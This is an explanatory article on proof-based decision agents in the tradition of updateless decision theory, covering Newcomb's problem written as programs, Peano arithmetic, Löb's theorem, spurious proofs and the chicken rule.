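# Proof-Based and Modal Decision Theory Agents

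## What is a proof-based decision agent, and what logic does it rest on?

A proof-based decision agent is a computer program that chooses its action by searching for formal proofs of statements of the form "if I output this action, the world returns this payoff". It has access to its own source code and to the source code of the world that contains it. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov described the first such agents on the discussion site LessWrong in 2010 and 2011. Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and others, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, continued the work until about 2015. Searching through proofs is far too slow for real problems, so the agents serve as idealised models for stating exactly what choosing well could mean for a program that is part of the world it is choosing about.

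Decision theory usually starts from a function that gives the payoff of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest payoff. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare this to playing a video game, where the player sits outside the game and the game turns button presses into pictures. An agent inside its world has no such function. It has only the world, and its own action is one of the facts about that world. The problem is clearest when the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, which is the starting point of Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). The program will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another. If a deterministic program without inputs returns 1, then its returning 2 is as logically impossible as 7 being even.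 Claims about what would follow if a computation had an output other than its actual one are called logical counterfactuals. A theory of choice for such agents needs some account of them, because comparing options seems to consist almost entirely of making such claims.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and that the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

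| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) expressed the story in a few lines of code. Below, U is the universe program, which outputs the payoff, and A is the agent, which returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both.

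```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                           # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor here works by running the agent, so it is never wrong. If A returns 1, it does so in both calls and U returns 1,000,000. If A returns 2, the opaque box stays empty and U returns 1,000. No deterministic program used in place of A can produce the other two outcomes in the table.

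The universe program U takes no input. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov points out that one can replace each of U's calls to the agent A with A's code, leaving nothing that could vary, so the calls are not slots for different actions. Nesov also considers a predictor that runs a different program that always has the same output as A but looks nothing like it. Searching that universe's code for calls to A would find the agent's choice but miss the prediction. A list of the places where its code appears is therefore not enough for the agent, which has to work out from the universe program what depends on its output.

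### What causal and updateless decision theory recommend

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what the act brings about. The predictor has already made its prediction, so nothing the agent does now can change the probability p that the million is in the opaque box. Taking only that box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is more for every value of p. The formal version built on causal graphs cuts the action off from its causes, sets it directly and traces its effects, which do not include the prediction. The usual complaint, in the words of Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, is that people who take one box "tend to walk away rich". Causal theorists grant this and reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate beforehand a disposition to take one box, even though the act itself remains a mistake. Spencer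 and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the usual premise for two-boxing, that an option is better if it does better in every state the agent cannot affect, and defend two-boxing on other grounds. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

In Newcomb's problem, updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends taking only the opaque box. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed judging each possible output of a decision algorithm by all its consequences, in every program that contains the algorithm or something logically equivalent to it. In Newcomb's problem the output settles both the prediction and the choice, so an output of 1 goes with $1,000,000 and an output of 2 with $1,000. Later statements of the theory, such as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, have the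 agent choose a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, and judge it by the beliefs it held before observing anything, hence the name. The two formulations agree in Newcomb's problem because there is only one situation to plan for. Dai's agent was to learn the consequences of each output from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but Dai did not specify how the subroutine would work. The proof-based agent uses a search for proofs to do this.

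The dispute continues even if the predictor is infallible. Causal theorists such as Howard Sobel hold that a person who takes one box would still have done better by taking both, and would have received $1,001,000. No run of U produces that payoff. A causal theorist can answer that one should hold the first call to A fixed, since the prediction comes first, and change only the second. But then two calls to the same program return different outputs. The updateless theorist changes both calls together, but if A in fact returns 1, supposing that it returns 2 is just as contradictory. The two camps disagree about which impossible case to consider, and neither can get an answer simply by running the code.

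### The logic

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a machine to check each step of a proof. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. For example, the axiom "x + 0 = x for every x" followed by "2 + 0 = 2" is a two-line proof. Most of the work on these agents uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, govern successor, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction, which says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction lets PA prove, for instance, that 0 + x = x for every x.

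Arithmetic can describe programs because any text can be coded as a number, and the steps of a computation then become arithmetic on codes. "A() = 1" is shorthand for an arithmetical statement, roughly that some number codes a complete run of A ending in the output 1. When an ordinary program halts, PA proves what its output is, because the record of the run can serve as the proof.

An agent that reasons about itself also needs its own source code. It can get this by quining, a trick in which a program rebuilds its full text from a partial copy. This avoids the regress of storing a full copy, which would itself need to contain a copy. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that, for any task that takes a program's source as input, there is a program that performs the task on its own source. For example, some program prints the number of characters in its own source. Sentences of arithmetic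 can also refer to themselves, in the sense that for any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger condition, as an exercise in Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows by adding to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the enlarged system is also consistent (this follows from Gödel's second theorem, below), but it is unsound because the new axiom is false. The two conditions are easy to confuse. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) first wrote that a system would be inconsistent if an agent took an action the system had proved it would not take, then changed the word to "unsound" after a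 reader objected. The action makes a theorem of the system false, but the system need not also prove the theorem's negation.

The arrow in "A() = 2 → U() = 1000" is material implication, which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. Any implication with a false left side is therefore true, so "if 0 = 1, the opaque box is full" and "if 0 = 1, the opaque box is empty" are both true. Classical logic likewise lets one prove any statement from a contradiction, a rule known as the principle of explosion. People are ordinarily more selective about what follows from an impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein observe that one can sensibly discuss how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve), and that the discussion would still make sense if P were proved not to equal NP.

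If A in fact returns 1, then "A() = 2 → U() = 1000" is true, but so are "A() = 2 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1000000000", because "A() = 2" is false. An agent therefore can't use truth to pick out the conditional that describes Newcomb's problem. It can sometimes use provability instead, since the first conditional has a short proof from the text of U alone, without examining A. This fails if PA also proves "A() ≠ 2", because PA then proves the other conditionals too. Preventing such spurious proofs is a large part of designing these agents.

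Proofs are texts that can be coded as numbers, so PA can express claims about its own proofs. The formula □φ means "PA proves φ", or more precisely "some number codes a PA proof of φ". For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. When φ has a proof, PA can verify it step by step, so PA also proves □φ. But when φ has no proof, it does not follow that PA proves ¬□φ.

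Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. The argument uses a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA is consistent, it cannot prove G, and PA can itself prove this implication. If PA could also prove its own consistency, it could therefore prove that G has no proof, and hence prove G. More generally, a consistent PA cannot prove that any particular statement lacks a PA proof. Because an inconsistent system proves everything, even "PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 5" implies that PA is consistent. An agent reasoning in PA therefore cannot prove that an unlimited search for a particular proof will fail.

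Löb's theorem (1955) states that if PA proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "PA proves φ", then PA proves φ. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, which expresses the reliability of its proofs of φ, only when it proves φ anyway. A discussion of LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) again uses the example 2 + 2 = 5. PA refutes this equation, so in PA "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5 and be inconsistent, which gives Gödel's second theorem as a special case.

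Schwarz illustrates the reasoning with a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument fails in arithmetic, which cannot express "is true". But arithmetic can express "is provable", and with that substitution, and □φ → φ as a premise, the reasoning becomes a valid proof of φ.

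MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced LaVictoire's paper, explains that Löb's theorem interests the institute because it illustrates the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. For example, let A be a program that returns 1 if PA proves A() = 1, and returns 2 otherwise. PA can prove □(A() = 1) → A() = 1 directly from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves A() = 1, and the program returns 1.

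That program must determine whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always do. A program can list all PA proofs one by one and will eventually reach a proof of φ if there is one, but otherwise it will search forever. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers, for any program, whether the program ever halts. If asked about a program that lists PA proofs and stops at the first proof of 0 = 1, it would answer "no", provided PA is consistent. Slepnev's 2010 agent capped the length of proofs instead, but Slepnev later objected that the cap is a "magic constant" which nothing in the universe program determines, and used the oracle. Soares and Fallenstein also accept a device that nobody can build, because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical algorithm.

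The oracle also changes what PA can prove about the agent. PA proves the output of every ordinary program that halts. However, an agent with an oracle may act because some proof does not exist, and by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. The agent still has only one possible output, but PA cannot in general derive it.

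## How does an agent choose by searching for proofs?

The agent in Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* goes through all formal proofs up to a fixed length L and looks for theorems of the form "A() = a → U() = u", where a is an action and u is a number. Each such theorem promises a payoff for an action. When the search is over, the agent returns the action with the highest promised payoff. In outline:

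```
def A():
    action, payoff = 2, None            # default, if the search finds nothing
    for proof in all_PA_proofs_up_to(L):
        if proof proves "A() = a → U() = u" for some a and u:
            if payoff is None or u > payoff:
                action, payoff = a, u
    return action
```

Slepnev's post does not specify what the agent should do if the search finds no such theorem, but the discussion below it suggests a random or fixed action. Here the default is action 2, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so that the agent never takes one box merely because its search failed.

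A checks proofs about U instead of running it to learn its payoff. Running U would start another copy of A, which would run U again, and so on without end. There are finitely many texts of length L or less to check, so A halts, and so does U, which calls A. However, the number of texts grows exponentially with L, and nobody could carry out the search even for a problem as small as Newcomb's. The agent must also be able to compare payoffs, and *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out that a later version of the agent can do this for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general.

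### The agent in Newcomb's problem

Two short proofs follow from the text of U, the universe program for Newcomb's problem.

- Assume A() = 1. Then the opaque box contains 1,000,000 and U returns its content. Hence A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000.
- Assume A() = 2. Then the opaque box is empty and U returns 0 + 1,000. Hence A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

Neither proof uses A's internal workings. If the search reaches the second theorem first, the agent records action 2 with a payoff of 1,000, then replaces it with action 1 and a payoff of 1,000,000 when it reaches the other theorem. If the search finds no theorem with a higher payoff, the agent returns 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

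It is not obvious that the search won't find a proof of a higher payoff. If A returns 1, then "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000" is true, and an agent that found a proof of it would take both boxes.

Slepnev answers that the agent makes the left side of the theorem it selects true by acting on it. Suppose the agent returns action a because u was the highest payoff it found. Then PA proves A() = a → U() = u, and A() = a is true because the agent returned a. If PA proves only true statements, U() = u is also true, so the agent receives the payoff stated in the theorem. Now let L be large enough for the search to reach the short proof about taking one box. The highest payoff it finds is then at least 1,000,000, so U returns at least 1,000,000. This happens only if A returns 1, so the agent takes one box. The search cannot find a theorem that assigns a billion to taking both boxes, because the agent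 would act on it and receive 1,000, and PA would have proved a false statement.

The argument assumes that PA is sound, but it only needs PA to be consistent. A and U both halt, so PA proves what their outputs are. If PA also proved something false about those outputs, it would be inconsistent.

This settles what the agent receives, but not whether it could also prove, say, "A() = 2 → U() = 0" about the option it rejects. A commenter on Slepnev's post worked through this case. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for the same action, so A() = 2 would imply a contradiction. By the principle of explosion, PA could also prove A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000 in a few more lines. If those lines fit within L, the agent would take both boxes and not receive that payoff, which is impossible if PA is consistent. So although it is logically impossible for the agent to take both boxes, the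 only payoff it can prove for doing so is 1,000, except perhaps through proofs so close to the limit that they leave no room for the extra lines.

Slepnev considered this a workable account of what it means to say that a deterministic program "could" have acted otherwise. The account covers only the agent's own actions. Suppose A uses the same method to work out what would follow if a simple program that always returns 1 returned 2 instead. PA quickly proves that the program does not return 2, so A can derive anything from the assumption that it does. Nothing prevents this, because A's decision does not determine the program's output.

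The guarantee also depends on L. If the search stopped after finding the theorem about two boxes but before finding the theorem about one, the agent would take both. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's later *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) noted that a large enough L lets the search find the direct proofs, which overrule any misleading ones. The L required varies by problem, and the agent cannot read it directly from U.

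### Why the agent cannot predict its own choice

We have just proved that A returns 1. A has its own source code and all the facts we used, so it might seem able to prove this too. If it did, it could also prove that A() ≠ 2, which makes the statement "if A takes both boxes, it gets a billion" vacuously true. The agent would find this theorem and wrongly take both boxes.

Our proof relied on the consistency of PA. To conclude that A returns 1, we must know that the search will not find a proof that action 2 leads to higher utility, so we must know that certain statements have no proof. PA can prove "if PA is consistent, then A() = 1", but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency to remove the condition.

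Because the agent searches only for proofs up to length L, a weaker claim is enough, roughly that no contradiction has a proof of about length L or less. PA can prove this for any particular L by checking the finitely many candidate proofs one by one. PA can also prove A() = 1, since the complete record of A's run serves as a proof, but that record includes the whole search and is far longer than L. Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) notes that the agent's actual action is provable in the theory it uses, but the agent does not reach that proof before it has to act.

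If PA is consistent, no proof of A() = 1 is short enough to leave room for a few more lines within L. With those lines, the agent would prove that taking two boxes pays a billion and act on it, which would make PA inconsistent. An early proof of U() = 1,000,000 is ruled out for the same reason. The agent could combine it with A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 to conclude that A() ≠ 2, and again derive the billion.

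A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed adding the agent's decision rule to its theory as an axiom: if A() = a → U() = u and A() = b → U() = v, and u is greater than v, then A() ≠ b. This axiom makes the theory inconsistent. With it, the two theorems about Newcomb's problem give A() ≠ 2, and hence A() = 1. But A() ≠ 2 also gives A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000. Applied to that implication and the one about one box, the axiom gives A() ≠ 1, a contradiction. Another participant concluded that the rule connecting arguments to actions has to stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. PA does contain a description of A's program, and so of its real rule, but that rule depends on which implications the search finds proofs of, while the proposed axiom depends on which implications are true.

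### Dai's proposal

Slepnev claimed credit only for this formalisation. It builds on Nesov's idea of ambient control, which builds on Dai's updateless decision theory, which builds on the timeless decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. According to Nesov, Yudkowsky contributed the idea that a decision can control the world through more points than the agent's own location, which left the problem of finding those points.

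Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, and did not yet use the name "updateless". It describes an algorithm S that receives its memories and observations as an input X and has to choose an output Y. Dai distinguished the choice's computational consequences, in programs that call S, from its logical consequences, in programs that call only something logically related to S, such as an equivalent of S or a subroutine that always returns the first bit of S's output.

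S comes with a list of programs P₁, P₂, … that it cares about, and a utility function V that scores their execution histories E₁, E₂, … taken together. For each possible output Y, the "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies a probability distribution P_Y over these histories. S returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · V(E₁, E₂, …),

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories. Dai regarded this formula as a placeholder until someone worked out how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics.

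The formula has no step in which S revises its probabilities after an observation, but one of Dai's examples shows that S can still act as if it did. A program draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far and gives a probability that the next ball is red, which the program scores logarithmically. Across all 10! possible orders, S gets the best average score by answering with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also the answer Bayesian updating gives.

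Slepnev's agent is much simpler, but it is fully specified. It has one world program instead of a list, receives no observations and uses no probabilities. Nesov's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the resulting approach as a variant of updateless decision theory that replaces the mathematical intuition subroutine with first-order logic, the standard logic in which PA is written.

### Ambient control

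A reader of Slepnev's post asked what the search for proofs adds to a much simpler method: replace every call to A in the world program by the constant 1 and run it, do the same with the constant 2, and choose whichever gives more. For the original version of Newcomb's problem the answer is nothing, since the simple method also takes one box. The difference shows in the variant from *Controlling Constant Programs* in which the predictor runs an equivalent but differently written program, here called B:

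```
def U2():
    opaque = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                           # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The simple method finds only one call to A. Replacing that call with the constant 2 gives 1,000 more than replacing it with the constant 1, whatever B returns, so the method takes both boxes. A causal decision theorist makes the same calculation, holding the prediction fixed.

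The proof-searching agent needs no list of places where it occurs. If PA proves A() = B(), perhaps by matching the steps of the two programs without working out what either returns, then A() = 1 implies B() = 1, so the opaque box is full and U2 returns 1,000,000. Likewise, A() = 2 implies that U2 returns 1,000. The agent takes one box if L is large enough for the proof of equivalence and the rest of the reasoning. If L is too small, the agent may find no payoff for either action and fall back on its default.

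Nesov called this ambient control because the agent's influence has no fixed location. The world program need not mention the agent. If a third equivalent program replaced the remaining call to A, the agent would still choose correctly if it could prove the equivalences. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage over representing the situation as a graph, with one node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. Drawing that graph requires recognising the algorithm even in obfuscated code, and deciding how to connect an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Using it also requires a rule for how a change to one algorithm's output affects the others. A proof of "A() = a → U() = u" accounts for these dependencies implicitly, but only where a proof exists, and with a random opponent there may be no single payoff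 to prove.

Giving the agent a world program with a slot for its action can hide some of the ways the outcome depends on that action. Nesov's third version of Newcomb's problem takes the action as an input but still runs B for the prediction. The problem is the same, but an agent that looked only at the slot would miss the prediction. Nesov therefore recommends filling the slot with A() and letting the agent work out every dependence from scratch. In the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits*, one reader argued that any world program containing A could be rewritten as a function of A. The reply was that there are many ways to do this. One rewriting ignores its input and repeats the original code. Another turns one copy of the agent into an input but misses a slightly altered copy, so an agent relying on it could defect against its own equivalent in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

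A program without inputs has only one output, so it is an odd thing to maximise. *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* accepts that the value is fixed and calls its definition the agent's preference. How the definition is written matters to the agent. The one-line program "return 1000000" has the same value as Newcomb's problem with an agent that takes one box, but nothing in the one-line program depends on the agent. The definition can also be any set of axioms that fixes the value, as long as the agent can prove things from them.

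The agent then derives the table of actions and payoffs instead of starting with it. Nesov defines a utility function as a function F for which the agent can prove F(A()) = U() and can prove which payoff F assigns to each possible action. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second requirement rules out the function that assigns U() to every action, which is useless for choosing. Only one F over the possible actions meets both requirements. If F and G both met them but assigned different payoffs to some possible action, the agent could prove that the action leads to both payoffs and hence to a contradiction, which the earlier argument excludes.

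### True implications are not enough

The agent works with proofs, but one might think that any reliable source of true implications would do as well. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave a counterexample, using a world that returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent relies on a subroutine that gives probabilities for mathematical statements, as in Dai's proposal, and the subroutine assigns 99% to each of these:

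- A() = 1 → U() = 1
- A() = 2 → U() = 5

The agent returns 2 and receives 5. Both implications are then true, the first only because the agent did not return 1. The subroutine has accepted no false statement, yet because of it the agent receives 995 less than it could have. Measuring how much probability such subroutines give to false statements would therefore not reveal the problem with this one, though the commenter had once thought that such a test might work. Another participant, who had discussed the subroutine with Dai, came to doubt the whole idea, on the grounds that proving it correct would require many assumptions about good behaviour that real mathematical intuition does not satisfy.

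Giving the agent all the true implications would not help either. If the agent does not take an action, every implication from that action to a payoff is true, however high the payoff. An agent that chooses the action with the highest implied payoff would then have to take an action it does not take, which is a contradiction. So no source can give this agent all and only the true implications.

Proof search avoids both difficulties in this example. The agent will find the implication that matters, "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000", if L is large enough, because it has a short proof from the text of U. The agent also does not accept every implication that its choice happens to make true. If it returns 1, then "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000" is vacuously true, but PA proves that action 2 has a payoff of 5, so it can prove this implication only if it can also prove A() ≠ 2. The agent is safe from such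 theorems as long as its search does not reach a proof that it will not take some action.

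## What goes wrong when the agent can prove what it will do?

Slepnev's first agent searches right up to its limit before it compares payoffs, and this protects it from misleading proofs about its own choice. An agent that stops as soon as it has one payoff for each action can fail at a much easier decision than Newcomb's problem. Suppose it may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about the money:

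```
def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    return 5
```

Short proofs from the text of U give a payoff of 5 for taking the $5 and 10 for taking the $10. An agent that finds these proofs takes the $10. But suppose it first finds a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0". It records 0 as the payoff of the $10 bill, looks no further, and takes the $5. The implication is then true because its left side is false.

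*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how such a proof can arise even though the $10 bill pays 10. Each line below is a theorem of PA, and □ again means "PA proves".

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5. This follows from the text of U.
2. □(A() = 5 → U() = 5). PA can check the proof of line 1.
3. (∗) The agent finds the proof of line 1 and records 5 for the $5 bill.
4. □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10). The agent has only one output.
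5. □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0). An implication with a refuted left side is provable, whatever its right side.
6. (∗) □(A() = 5) → the agent finds the proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and records 0 for the $10 bill.
7. □(A() = 5) → A() = 5. By lines 3 and 6, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
8. A() = 5. This follows from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

Line 7 shows only that the agent takes the $5 if PA proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, and since everything PA proves is true, the agent really takes the $5.

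The two starred steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it", which requires the agent to know a good deal about its own search order. For line 6, it must know that a proof of payoff 0 for the $10 bill, if one exists, comes before a proof of any other payoff for that bill, including the direct proof of 10. These steps cannot work for both bills under every search order. If they did, the agent could swap the bills in the argument and prove A() = 10 as well, and PA would be inconsistent.

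### Which searches are exposed

The danger comes from settling on the first payoff the agent proves for an action. The 2010 agent avoids this, but it needs a length limit to determine when it stops. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev notes that without a limit, the agent might prove a "silly" implication first, stop there, and make it true by acting on it.

*Embedded Agency* describes a design that fails regardless of the order in which the agent searches for proofs. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it defaults to the $10, which is the better choice. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If P is provable, the agent's search will succeed, through P or some similar statement, and it will take the $5. Then U returns 5, so the first half of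 P is true, and the second half is true because the agent did not take the $10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent therefore always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it does not. If it instead accepted any proof about the two payoffs and took the better bill, the result would depend on the order in which it searched through proofs. Searching short proofs first works here because the direct proofs are very short. However, replacing U with a program that provably does the same thing but is harder to analyse makes the direct proofs longer, while a spurious proof can bypass the complicated code and stay about as short as before.

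Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested defining a silly implication as one whose left side has a disproof shorter than any direct proof of the implication. Slepnev replied that adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this test. Any guarantee would then depend on exactly how the system orders its proofs, which nobody knew how to reason about formally.

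Making the agent uncertain doesn't help much either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the choice between the bills, the same argument can still apply within that 95%. If it is uncertain about its own hardware, it treats every action as possible, but it can attach the wrong consequences to an unusual one. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects that going right would mean it had gone insane, with many other bad results, so it goes left. Its estimate may be correct for accidents caused by cosmic rays, but that is no reason to avoid the right path.

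### Proofs that make themselves true

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten updateless decision theory, and others asked for a formal example. Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In it, an agent A receives a proof from another program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise, A works out the problem itself.

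```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is valid and its conclusion, for some a and u, is
       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise solve the problem some other way
```

U returns 5 if A takes action 1 and 10 if A does anything else. Let X be the statement "if A takes action 1, U returns 5, and if it does not, U returns at most 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then passes that proof to A. The definitions of X and Q refer to each other, which quining allows.

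Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, A verifies it, and A takes action 1. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because A took action 1. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this from the text of the programs, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and A receives 5 when it could have had 10.

In an earlier example, a subroutine misled the agent with true statements that the agent could not prove. In Slepnev's example, Q gives A a valid proof, and A checks every line. Nesov attributed the trouble to Q's selectiveness. An ordinary search accepts any proof it finds, including the natural one that favours the other action. Q skips natural proofs and returns only one particular spurious proof, which A then acts on. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot safely rely on just any source of valid proofs, because a suitable source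 could lead it to take any action.

A harmful proof search could also arise without anyone designing it to mislead. Suppose U performs a long calculation before returning 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best must follow this calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can skip it. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent might make the correct choice because of a spurious proof.

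### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy was to make the agent act against any proof that it will not take some action. By Nesov's own account, an explicit version dates from April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev later posed a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much cleaner result in that setting. Slepnev published the combined agent in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. It has three steps:

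1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

The first step is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. In this step, the agent checks, for every action, whether it can prove that it won't take that action. The halting oracle lets it search without a limit on proof length. The agent considers payoffs only in step 2, after it has checked every action.

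For Newcomb's problem, where action 1 takes the opaque box and action 2 takes both, two lemmas show that the agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. As before, both follow from the text of U, without any facts about how A works.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would mean that taking one box makes U return both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. The agent would find this proof in step 1 and return 1, unless it had already found a proof of A() ≠ 2 and returned 2. Either way, it would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, so PA would be unsound. The same argument rules out a second payoff for action 2.

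Step 1 therefore finds nothing, again because PA is sound. Step 2 finds exactly the two payoffs in Lemma 1. Step 3 then returns 1, so U returns 1,000,000.

A reader objected that this proof, which implies A() ≠ 2, should trigger the chicken rule. But the rule applies only to proofs in PA, and this one assumes that PA is sound. Slepnev suggested that one could carry out the whole argument in a stronger system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that used ZFC in its own search would also take one box, but proving this would require assuming that ZFC is sound.

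Step 1 needs less than soundness. Commenters on Slepnev's post worked out what is enough when the agent checks two actions in a fixed order. For the first action, PA only has to be consistent. If PA proved that the agent does not take that action, it would also prove that this proof exists and therefore, given the agent's code, that the agent does take the action, which is a contradiction. The agent reaches the second check only if the first found no proof, and PA cannot prove that the first found none without the added assumption that PA is consistent. The argument for the second action therefore requires that PA remain consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom. Both conditions hold if PA is sound.

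Since PA never proves A() ≠ a, adding A() = a to its axioms produces no contradiction for any available action a. Every option then has a consistent set of consequences, although these may still differ from what we would intuitively expect. Slepnev also valued the model for its definition of an optimal action. If PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent returns the action with the highest payoff. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up, and Slepnev was unwilling to call any choice optimal in such a world. One commenter proposed assigning a payoff of 0 in these cases. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but noted that such worlds often arise in games between different players, which had no good solution yet.

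In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) compares the chicken rule to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. If a program could predict whether any given program halts, one could write another program that runs this predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. Under the chicken rule, the agent would likewise do the opposite of what its own formal system predicts it will do.

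Nesov also describes a version without an oracle. Before choosing, the agent checks all proofs up to a little more than 2L in length, where L is the length of the longer of the two direct proofs in Newcomb's problem. If it finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action. If a proof no longer than L gave a rival payoff for taking one box, combining it with the direct proof would yield a proof of A() ≠ 1 short enough for the agent to find. The agent would then take one box, making the proven statement false. A sound system therefore has no rival proof that the agent could find before the direct one. The programmer must know L, or an upper bound on it, in advance. A commenter noted that changing how far the agent checks also changes its code, which could change L. Nesov replied that this does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where the direct proofs do not depend on the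 agent's code, but that it could elsewhere.

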